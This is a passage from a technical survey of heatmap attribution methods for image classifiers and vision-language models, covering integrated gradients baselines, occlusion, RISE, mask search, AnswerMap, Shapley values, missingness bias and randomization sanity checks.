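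Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much the baseline matters on 500 ImageNet photos with the classifier ResNet18. They used DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour baseline and 0.304 with a blurred one, nearly double the score with black. Part of the gain may come from the test itself, which also replaces the pixels it removes and may favour a baseline that resembles the replacement.

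### Using several baselines

If no single baseline is right, one response is to use many. Expected gradients computes integrated gradients for n baselines and averages the results:

EGᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ IGᵢ(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾)

For f, averaging the attributions from baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives each input 0.25. The total of 0.5 equals f(1, 1) minus the average score of the two baselines, so a modified form of completeness still holds. Averaging also reduces the blind spots, because a pixel that matches one baseline probably differs from another. But the two baselines still give different attributions, and the average hides the difference. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients, which takes its baselines from the training data, often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background.

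Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object to weighting all baselines equally. They use six baselines: black, white, the photo's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of random noise. For each baseline, they compute a heatmap and count how many of its top-scored pixels they must hide before the model's score falls to a set fraction of its original value. A baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count. With only two baselines, one needing 1,000 pixels and the other 4,000, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. If the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) had those weights, each input of f would get 0.4.

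Weighting the baselines beat averaging them equally on all seven classifiers tested. The deletion score improved from 0.044 to 0.029 on ResNet50 and from 0.132 to 0.106 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. But the comparison favours weighting, because baselines get more weight when they do well at removing pixels, and the deletion score measures much the same thing. The other measure, overlap with the object, tests plausibility.

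Computing the weights still requires choosing a fill value for the hidden pixels, a choice the weights were supposed to remove. To save time, the search relies on the score falling steadily as more pixels are hidden. It doesn't always do so. In the ladybug photo, a few extra pixels changed the classifier's answer to a newt. The extra runs also make the method slower than expected gradients, and Tran and colleagues describe it as trading time for quality.

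### Taking a different path

Other researchers keep the baseline and change the path from it to the photo. Along a straight path, broad shapes and fine texture appear at the same rate. Kim and colleagues argue that networks respond erratically to the fine texture and that these responses accumulate as speckle in the heatmap.

Their method, spectral integrated gradients, brings in broad shapes first. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between photo and baseline as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition:

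x − x′ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term is a simple pattern, made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers, and σᵢ is its strength. The path adds the patterns from strongest to weakest, with some overlap. A pixel that is black in both the photo and the baseline can still get a score, because it can take other values along the path.

An older method, guided integrated gradients, changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, in order to avoid stretches where the gradient is erratic. Kim and colleagues tested all three methods with each baseline:

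| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path depends least on the baseline, and it takes only about 16% longer to compute than the straight-line path of ordinary integrated gradients. But its lead over the ordinary method is 0.189 with a black baseline and only 0.010 with a blurred one, so someone using the ordinary method could get most of the benefit by changing the baseline. With the average-colour baseline, the guided path performs best. A comparison of path methods that uses only black baselines may therefore mostly measure how well each method works with a bad baseline.

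Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding the strongest patterns first gives the closest possible approximation of the picture at each stage, but doesn't make the heatmap faithful. The method is also sensitive to the setting that controls how much the patterns overlap. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ImageNet score on ResNet18 from 0.342 to 0.230. On text classifiers, the method's usual setting did worse than ordinary integrated gradients in three of four tests, so it may not suit a path through a VLM's text tokens.

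The target score also mattered. When they explained the logit instead of the probability, DiffID fell by 0.129 on average. They attribute this to unstable gradients when logits saturate. Another possible reason is that DiffID tracks the model's confidence, which favors heatmaps computed from the probability.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) proposed a path that starts from a blurred photo and gradually sharpens it. Kim and colleagues still had to choose the starting point by setting a maximum blur, although the paper's abstract states that the method removes the need to choose a baseline for perception tasks. The heatmap can explain only what happens after that starting point, and the blurred photo may already contain the original's overall colour.

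Two methods try to keep every image along the path realistic, since classifiers don't normally see half-darkened photos. They route the path through the internal space of an image-generating network. On ImageNet with ResNet18 and black baselines, they scored 0.150 and 0.160, against 0.159 for the straight line. Unrealistic images may still cause problems, but avoiding them this way made no real difference.

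### Starting from a point of indecision

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose that a neutral input is one on the decision boundary, where the network does not favour one class over another, rather than one that looks empty to a person. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, samples points on the boundary and picks one for each input by a preset rule. They also want a positive score to mean that a change pushed the input towards its class.

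This conflicts with the advice to use a baseline with a score near zero. In the bus formula, the model switches to another answer when S falls to 6. A baseline with both numbers at a legibility of 0.3 and no glare lies exactly on that boundary. From this baseline, integrated gradients gives each number 2 and the glare −0.5, compared with 5 and −0.5 from the empty baseline, so the glare looks two and a half times as important relative to a number. The boundary baseline is suited to explaining why the model chose "14" over another answer, while the empty baseline accounts for the whole logit.

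Morasso and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data with few inputs. Photos are harder because a small, carefully chosen change can move almost any photo across a boundary. The nearest boundary point may therefore be the kind of adversarial image that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. A VLM also has a separate boundary between "14" and each other possible answer, so the user must first choose which answer to compare with "14", as they would for a target score that measures one answer's lead over another.

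### When the input is an image and a question

A VLM's baseline has to specify the text as well as the image. One option is to replace the photo and keep the question. Another is to replace both. An invented formula shows the consequences. Let v be the evidence in the image and q the wording of the question, each running from 0 (replaced) to 1 (present), and let the logit of "14" be

S = v + 2q + 6vq

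The last term is large because the bus number is most useful when the input also includes the question asking for it. With both present, S is 9.

| Baseline | S at the baseline | Image's score | Question's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced, question kept | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Both replaced | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Image kept, question replaced | 1 | 0 | 8 |

In the first row, the baseline score of 2 is the language prior, the score the model would give "14" from the text alone, and the image gets credit for the rest. In the second row, integrated gradients splits the joint term of 6 equally, so the image's score falls from 7 to 4 even though the model and the photo are the same.

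The May 2026 study *Real Images, Worse Judgments* asked VLMs to rate how concrete a word is while showing them a picture irrelevant to the rating. Its heatmaps used a "structure-preserving" baseline, which keeps the chat template and special tokens but replaces the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image. The baseline therefore still has the form of a conversation, so less of the score difference comes from breaking the format.

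For the word "nature", image tokens received 0.2% of the total attribution when Qwen2.5-VL saw a white image and 4.5% when it saw noise. With two real photos, the shares were 7.8% and 9.9%, and the model's rating rose from 3 to 5, while people rated the word 2.92. The increase fits the study's argument that an irrelevant picture influenced the rating, though it comes from one word and one model. A white control image was better than a black one, because a black image would have matched the baseline, leaving the image tokens with no attribution.

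The study ignores the signs of the token scores when adding them up, so these percentages are not shares of the change in the model's score. If two text tokens scored 5 and −4 and the image scored 1, this method would give the image a share of 10%, although the image accounted for half of the net change of 2. The study also used eight steps to approximate the integral, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so it would be worth checking whether the signed scores add up to the net change.

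Replacing both the image and the question with a baseline suits a comparison of their contributions. For a heatmap of image regions, keeping the question fixed is usually better. Halfway along the joint path, the model receives a faded photo and a half-erased question, so its gradients there may have little to do with what the user asked. With the question fixed, the model receives the full question at every step, and the attributions add up to the photo's contribution beyond the language prior. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6 with a black image and 0.9 with the photo, the heatmap divides only the difference of 0.3 among the regions. Reporting this difference alongside the heatmap is useful because rescaling the colours hides it.

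The result can also depend on where in the model the image is replaced. The black image in this study passes through the vision encoder and produces ordinary image tokens. The method then interpolates between those tokens' vectors and the photo's vectors inside the language model, so the points in between don't correspond to a gradually brightening photo. Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler baseline, replacing token vectors with zeros or with the vector of a mask token. Sundararajan and colleagues found that zeros worked for text, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but this may not be true of image tokens.

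### What completeness cannot guarantee

Completeness ensures that a heatmap accounts for the whole score difference, but the heatmap may still not show how the model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many inferences about a model's behavior, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over different orders of adding the inputs.

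Three models with one input x show why. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Effect of raising x slightly below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in every row, because it depends only on the two ends of the path. The score doesn't show whether raising x would increase the output, decrease it or leave it unchanged. A positive score on a region therefore doesn't guarantee that making the region slightly clearer would favour the answer. The plain gradient distinguishes the three cases, even though it is zero for the saturated model in the second row.

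The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include functions that agree at the baseline and at the input but differ near the input. Even moderately large neural networks satisfy this. Second, the scores must be used to infer the model's behaviour near the input, while the baselines lie farther away. Under these assumptions, a test based on the scores is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. A test guaranteed to detect a property 80% of the time will, for some models without that property, raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

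Most remedies for baseline dependence don't avoid this problem. Expected gradients is still linear, and it is complete relative to the average baseline. The spectral path is also linear because it depends only on the two images, not on the model. The guided path depends on the model, which breaks linearity, but it would still give all three models in the table a score of 1. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM and T-MM because they aren't complete, but that doesn't show that they do better.

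The result concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on a particular VLM. The method may do better on trained networks than in the worst case, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report the failure in neural networks on real data. The scores still add up to the difference between the model's output on the photo and its output on the baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees.

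They recommend starting with a concrete task, such as checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark, and then querying the model directly. They prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. For the street photo, this would mean fading the bus number a little, asking the question again and recording how the probability of "14" changes.

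## How do occlusion and other perturbation methods find the regions an answer depends on?

Fading the bus number and asking the question again tests a single region. A perturbation heatmap repeats this test across the whole photo. The methods differ in which regions they alter, whether they alter them one at a time or in combination, and how they turn the model's outputs into scores. Most of the computation goes into running the model on every altered image.

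### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier recognised an object itself or guessed it from the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Written for any target score S, the occlusion score of a region r is

H(r) = S(x) − S(x with r hidden)

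Occlusion measures a region's necessity. A positive score means that hiding the region weakened the answer. If the occluding squares overlap, each pixel can take the average score of the squares that covered it.

In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the occluding square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". Recording the new answer along with the drop shows what the model falls back on. In a photo of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to writing on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to a wheel. The feature map's strong response was a poor guide to what the output depended on.

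Occlusion runs the model once on the original photo and once for each position of the square. A K × K grid without overlap needs K² + 1 runs, or 65 for an 8 × 8 grid. Overlapping squares require more runs. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared their own method with occlusion, using a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. That makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224-pixel photo.

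### Averaging over random masks

RISE hides many regions at once. It generates N random masks, whose values run from 1 where a pixel stays to 0 where it turns black. The model runs on every masked photo, and pixel λ gets the score

R(λ) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σᵢ S(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5 in the original experiments. If the soft edges of the masks are ignored, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, this is just the average target score over all the masks that keep the pixel.

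Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible. The software enlarges this grid smoothly to 256 × 256 pixels and crops a 224 × 224 piece at a random offset, so the cell boundaries fall in different places each time. Masking individual pixels instead would leave 2^50,176 possible masks to sample from, compared with 2^49 for the small grid, and could create adversarial patterns that change the answer by themselves.

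Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. Some heatmaps still contained background noise, especially when the objects in a photo differed in size. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many runs. This is slow for a VLM. On the hardware used for *AnswerMap*, 65 runs took 1.8 seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model and 5.9 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model. At those rates, 8,000 masks would take almost 4 minutes for the smaller model and about 12 minutes for the larger one.

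RISE can also explain generated text. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning model, using as the target score the probability of the next word given the words before it. They made heatmaps for "horse" and "carriage", which were in the caption, and for "white", which was not.

Perturbation methods can also measure changes in outputs other than probabilities, such as a robot's planned path. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied VLMs that guide a robot with the commands forward, left, right and stop. They blurred random groups of image tokens and measured how far the path shifted in position and direction. Each token's score was the average shift across the trials in which it was blurred, whereas RISE averages the model's score across the trials in which a region is visible. Discrete commands have no gradient,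 so when the researchers used integrated gradients, they had to explain the log-probability of the output tokens instead of the path.

### Searching for a mask

Another option is to search for the one mask that best separates the important regions from the rest. Xing and colleagues adapted an existing method of this kind, iGOS++, to VLMs. The mask M is 1 where the photo x stays and 0 where a blurred version x̃ replaces it:

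Φ(M) = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x̃

The search adjusts M to minimise

S(Φ(M)) − S(Φ(1 − M)) + g(M)

The first term is the target score with the chosen regions hidden, which should be low. The second is the score with only those regions visible, which should be high. The search therefore looks for regions that are both necessary and sufficient, and 1 − M is the heatmap. The last term is a set of penalties:

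g(M) = λ₁‖1 − M‖₁ + λ₂e^(−γt)‖1 − M‖₂ + λ₃BTV(M)

- The first penalty, with a weight of 1, grows with the total area hidden and keeps the heatmap small.
- The second also discourages hiding. It has a starting weight of 0.1 that fades as the step number t rises. It makes the problem smoother at the start, so the search is less likely to settle on a poor mask.
- The third, bilateral total variation, has a weight of 10 and discourages ragged masks.

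*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the group behind iGOS++, gives the third penalty as

BTV(M) = Σᵤ exp(−∇x(u)²/σ²) · |∇M(u)|^β

where ∇ is the difference between neighbouring pixels. A change in the mask costs a lot in an area of even colour and little along an edge in the photo. The edge of the mask can therefore follow the outline of the bus cheaply, but cutting across its plain yellow side is expensive.

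The group's previous method, I-GOS, optimized masks only to lower the score by hiding regions. It tended to find adversarial masks, which disrupted the important features without covering them. When the network was given only the pixels such a mask had selected, its confidence in the answer was low. Adding the second term made the optimization less likely to produce these masks.

The two-number bus shows another benefit. At the start nothing is hidden and S is saturated, as min(1, x₁ + x₂) was at (1, 1), so the first term alone would not lead the search to hide either number. The second term starts from a fully blurred photo, where revealing a little of either number raises S, so the search begins to hide both numbers in the first image and reveal them in the second. Once each number is half hidden, the first term starts to fall too, and the final heatmap includes both numbers.

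The original iGOS++ multiplies together two masks, one for each goal, and its objective has four score terms instead of two. Xing and colleagues' single mask cut the average time from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds per sample. Two masks did slightly better in five of six comparisons, such as an insertion score of 0.819 against 0.811 on the MMVP questions.

Every step of the search needs one forward pass per score term and a backward pass to update the mask, so the method requires access to the model's internals. Ordinary image-cropping software also blocks the gradient, so Xing and colleagues had to rewrite the cropping step for models that cut photos into tiles. But because the mask applies to the photo itself, the method works on models with several vision encoders, including ones that T-MM can't handle.

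A search can also work without gradients. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) ranks image regions for any chosen set of answer tokens by greedy search, which picks the best remaining region at each step. It then tracks each token's logit as the regions are added, to judge whether the token depends more on the image or on the language prior. A plain greedy ranking of n regions takes n(n + 1)/2 model runs, or 1,275 for 50 regions.

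### Asking about rows and columns

*AnswerMap* reduces the number of runs by never testing cells individually. It cuts the photo into K rows and K columns and shows the model each strip alone. With each strip it asks whether something, such as "a number 14 bus", is present. The logits of "yes" and "no" as the first answer token give a probability:

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the logit of "yes" is 2.2 higher than that of "no", p is 0.9. The score of the cell where row i crosses column j is

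M(i, j) = pᵢ(row) · pⱼ(column)

Suppose the bus is at the right-hand side of the photo, halfway up. With invented probabilities, a 3 × 3 grid might look like this:

| | Left column: 0.1 | Centre column: 0.2 | Right column: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row: 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Middle row: 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Bottom row: 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

AnswerMap finds the correct cell in six runs, one per strip, while occlusion on the same grid would take ten. The gap widens on larger grids because a K × K map takes 2K runs with AnswerMap and K² + 1 with occlusion. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs instead of 65, and on Qwen3-VL-4B it took 0.41 seconds instead of 1.80.

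Now suppose there are two number 14 buses, one at the top left and one at the bottom right:

| | Left column: 0.9 | Centre column: 0.1 | Right column: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row: 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Middle row: 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Bottom row: 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The top-right and bottom-left cells are as bright as the other two, although they contain no bus. The strips show which rows and columns contain a match but not which row goes with which column, so buses in those two cells instead would produce the same table. Four more runs, each showing the model only one of the bright cells, would identify which ones contain a bus. If both buses were in the same row, every bright cell would contain a bus.

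A more basic limitation is that the heatmap explains the model's answers to new questions about strips, not its original answer. If the model took "14" from a route sign at the bus stop, the map for "a number 14 bus" could still highlight the bus. When the user's query is a question, AnswerMap inserts the whole question in place of an object description, so the model has to judge whether "What number is on the bus?" is "present" in a strip. The map shows where the model finds something that fits the query. A separate test is needed to determine whether the original answer depended on that region, such as hiding the region and repeating the original question, which AnswerMap's developers also did.

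### Sharing the score among patches and words

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a score among pieces of the input. Imagine adding the pieces to an empty input one at a time and recording how much each one changes the score. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φⱼ = average over orders of [S(earlier pieces and j) − S(earlier pieces)]

In the earlier formula S = v + 2q + 6vq, v is the image and q the question. If the image comes first, it adds 1 and the question then adds 8. If the question comes first, it adds 2 and the image then adds 7. The averages are 4 for the image and 5 for the question, the same split that integrated gradients gave with both inputs replaced.

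Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, applied Shapley values to image patches and words together, blacking out the missing patches and replacing the missing words with a mask token. They used 16 patches for most samples. An input of 40 pieces, counting both patches and words, has more than a trillion subsets, so they sampled 2p + 1 subsets for p pieces, or 81 for 40 pieces. This took between 2 and 15 seconds per image-caption pair, depending on the model.

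They then added up the absolute values of the scores to estimate how much each model relied on text. On a benchmark of captions and slightly altered captions, the text's share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. By this measure, LXMERT relied more on the image and ALBEF more on the text. However, sampling errors don't cancel in a sum of absolute values, and there were about as many patches as words, so noise would push the shares towards 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank report that extra samples hardly change the average over a dataset, but they used ten times as many when they examined individual examples.

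### When another region is enough

Occlusion misses both numbers on the two-number bus, but methods that hide combinations of regions can detect them. The table below compares four methods on the earlier bus formula, S = 10 · min(1, f + s) − 0.5 · g, with an added stretch of road that has no effect on S. For RISE, each region has a 50% chance of being visible.

| Region | Occlusion | RISE | Shapley value | In the optimised mask's heatmap? |
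|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front number | 0 | 9.75 | 5 | Yes |
| Side number | 0 | 9.75 | 5 | Yes |
| Glare | −0.5 | 7.00 | −0.5 | No |
| Road | 0 | 7.25 | 0 | No |

RISE gives the road a score of 7.25 because at least one number is visible in three quarters of the masks, whether or not the road is visible. Only the differences within a RISE heatmap are informative, and they shrink as more regions contain the same evidence. With four legible numbers on the bus, each would score about 0.6 higher than the road instead of 2.5, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide.

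The retrospective on iGOS++ reports the same kind of redundancy in a real photo of a school bus. Occlusion could test combinations of cells too, but an 8 × 8 grid has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples.

A VLM may also keep its answer because it expects an object to be complete. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited essential parts out of pictures of familiar objects and found that ten VLMs often reported the missing part as visible, sometimes even after an external tool had indicated that it was absent. The dataset is small and diagnostic, so it doesn't show how common the error is in general. But if a model still answers that a bus has wheels after they are hidden, occlusion may give the wheels a low score even though the model used them in the full photo.

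### How large a piece to hide

If the occluding square is smaller than a digit, the bus number may stay legible wherever the square is placed, so every position scores close to zero. A square as large as the bus will change the answer but can't show which part of the bus mattered.

*AnswerMap* tests how grid size affects the heatmap, using 296 photos. Qwen3-VL-4B first pointed to an object, and the researchers then measured how many standard deviations the heatmap's value at that point was above the heatmap's average. The result was 0.75 for a 2 × 2 grid, 1.46 for 6 × 6, 1.14 for 8 × 8 and 0.22 for 40 × 40. On a photo 512 pixels wide, each column of the 40 × 40 grid is about 13 pixels across, too narrow for the model to recognise most objects.

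Multiplying the maps from several grids makes the choice of grid size matter less. A 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 grid together need 16 runs, the same as one 8 × 8 grid, and they scored 1.50. Their inner boundaries never coincide, so they divide each side of the photo into seven sections while keeping every strip wide enough to recognise things in. A region stays bright only if it is bright in both maps. The false cells remain because the combined map is still a row profile multiplied by a column profile.

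Optimised masks can be much finer. iGOS++ applied them to a network trained to detect COVID-19 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. The heatmap sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap highlighted a vague region of the chest. When everything except the character was blurred, the network still diagnosed COVID-19. Networks trained on X-rays with the characters removed did much better on new data.

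But a finer mask also allows more small, scattered changes that can mislead the network. To prevent this, the group used the smoothness penalty and a blurred fill, and added random noise to the photo at each step.

### What the fill adds

A grey or black square removes evidence but also adds a new shape to the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photo on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon.

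In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by blacking out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photos. When a random half of each photo was black, the predictions of the convolutional classifier ResNet-50 shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the photo was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to what was still visible. Filling the squares with the average colour or random colours gave similar results.

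This bias can make a heatmap useless. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that switches random sets of regions on and off and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. They tried eight fill colours, and the top regions for any two colours agreed little more than random choices would. Hiding the top regions also changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than hiding random ones. An optimised mask with a black fill did no better.

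Vision transformers kept their predictions far longer than ResNet-50, even with black squares. They did better still when the researchers dropped the tokens for the hidden squares, so that the network received no fill.

Most current VLMs have transformer encoders, so they may also be less affected, and a control experiment in *AnswerMap* supports this. Hiding a random eighth of the image changed 8.2% of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers about text in photos when the fill was grey, and 8.7% when it was a blur. When the random cells avoided every region that any tested heatmap had selected, both figures fell to 3.3%. For this model and this amount of hiding, the grey squares alone rarely changed an answer. RISE blacks out about half of the photo, which may have a larger effect. Hiding a random region of the same size takes little compute and would show whether it does.

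Blurring a region avoids sharp edges but may leave too much information in it. In Jain and colleagues' tests, blurring reduced the bias without removing it, and a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred photo showed. Petsiuk and colleagues add that a good classifier can often work out what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Blurs therefore tend to understate a region's importance, while flat colours tend to exaggerate it. To guard against understatement, the iGOS++ group checked that the classifier's confidence was close to zero on the fully blurred photo. The equivalent check for a VLM is to ask it the original question about that photo before making the heatmap.

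Xing and colleagues compared three fills for their optimised mask:

| Fill | MMVP insertion | MMVP deletion | MMStar insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photo | 0.811 | 0.366 | 0.953 |
| Random noise | 0.696 | 0.381 | 0.838 |
| Blank image | 0.644 | 0.407 | 0.805 |

The blur did best in all three columns, but its lead was much smaller on deletion, and noise had a slightly better deletion score on the CV-Bench questions. The test may favour a fill that resembles the one the test itself uses, as with baselines for integrated gradients.

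*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) surveys several other remedies. One is inpainting, in which a second model fills the hidden region with plausible content. The result looks natural, but the second model's choice of content influences the heatmap. If it paints "41" over "14", the heatmap shows the effect of changing the number rather than removing it. Averaging over many plausible fills reduces the dependence on any single fill but multiplies the number of runs.

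Retraining the model on partly hidden images is another remedy. It worked for ResNet-50, but the heatmap then explains the retrained model instead of the original.

Dropping tokens requires no replacement pixels, but in a VLM it has to happen before the vision encoder mixes information between patches. In their removal tests, Yuan and colleagues avoid this mixing problem by blurring patches in the photo and rerunning the encoder after each change. One run per token would take too much compute, so they hide the tokens in at most 20 groups.

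### Models available only through an API

Many of the strongest VLMs are available only through an API that returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but no gradients or attention weights. That rules out Grad-CAM, T-MM, integrated gradients, and Xing and colleagues' mask search, as well as retraining the model or dropping its tokens. Occlusion and AnswerMap need only the output probabilities. They also work directly on the photo, so they don't depend on how the provider tiles the image or merges its tokens.

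AnswerMap was run this way on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. For the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", an 8 × 8 grid took 16 calls and highlighted two trucks in the same rows. Multiplying several grids took 58 calls and narrowed the heatmap to the truck described. These were single examples with no removal test, so they show that the method runs on a closed model but not that its heatmaps for that model are faithful.

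Occlusion can be harder to run through an API because it needs the probability of the original answer after the image has changed. If the original answer was "14" and the model now writes "41", an API that lists only a few likely tokens may not include "14". AnswerMap mostly avoids this problem by using only yes-or-no questions.

If the API doesn't return probabilities, a user can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. With 100 repetitions, the estimated probability has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, enough to hide a weak effect. An 8 × 8 map would then take 1,600 calls with AnswerMap and 6,500 with occlusion.

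## Does the heatmap change when the model, the question or the image changes?

Every method so far uses the model to compute its heatmap, but the heatmap may still depend mostly on the photo. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no model, yet it would outline the bus and the digits on it in the street photo. A person who expects the model to have read the number could easily mistake that outline for an explanation.

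Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heatmaps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the output of an edge detector. Some heatmaps were strikingly similar to it, most of all those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Because looking at a heatmap can't show whether it depends on the model, the researchers proposed two randomization tests. Each test destroys something the model has learned and checks whether the heatmap changes.

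### Scrambling the weights

The first test replaces learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting with the layer that produces the logits and working down towards the pixels, and made a new heatmap at each stage. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained. They ran the same tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing.

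They used four measures to compare each new heatmap with the original:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if both heatmaps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs of the scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern patch by patch;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of a picture.

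Heatmaps for 50 ImageNet photos were compared with random noise to check that unrelated pictures score near zero. Every average score was within 0.005 of zero.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation heatmap looked almost the same with trained weights as with random ones, so it could not help a doctor find out how the trained network estimates age.

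With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the heatmap for a photo of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomizing the model's layers. Its similarity to the original heatmap stayed high on measures that ignore the signs of the scores, but the rank correlation that includes signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. So the heatmap looked much the same to a person, even though its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

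This happens because both methods multiply by pixel values. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0.2 and 1, and the trained network's gradients for them are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0, −0.08 and 0.6. If scrambling changes the gradients to −0.7, 0.5 and −0.5, the products become 0, 0.1 and −0.5. The signs of the nonzero products flip, but the darkest pixel still scores 0 and the brightest still has the largest score in absolute value. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients. The image's structure still dominated the resulting heatmaps, especially for MNIST digits, where the background is exactly zero.

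A network's design can also produce edges in the heatmap, even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. In an area of even colour, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs. The heatmap therefore outlines the edges whether the filter's weights are learned or random.

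### Scrambling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. If a heatmap looks the same for one of these networks as for a network trained on the correct labels, it can't show what the correctly trained network learned about how images relate to their labels.

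Heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign, and the digit stayed clearly visible. Someone who saw only the memorising network's heatmap might well accept it as a reasonable explanation.

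### What a pass proves

A method that fails these tests can't help find faults in a model, since its heatmap would look the same with or without the fault. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights. A program that drew random dots, seeded with a number computed from the weights, would pass with a high score but explain nothing. The tests therefore can't establish that a heatmap is faithful, whether faithfulness means sensitivity, necessity or sufficiency.

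Perturbation methods usually pass the weight randomization test easily because their scores come from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are random. The test is still worth running, as the face recognition study *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) shows. Faces tend to be in the middle of the picture, so a method that always highlighted the middle would look convincing. The study's own method, CorrRISE, produced nonsensical heatmaps once the recognition network had random weights, so it wasn't simply highlighting the middle.

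### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the principle of the test but object to the images. An MNIST image contains only a single digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, but a random one might too, because even random filters react to the only shape present. The two heatmaps could therefore match because of the task rather than the heatmap method. ImageNet photos, which often show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

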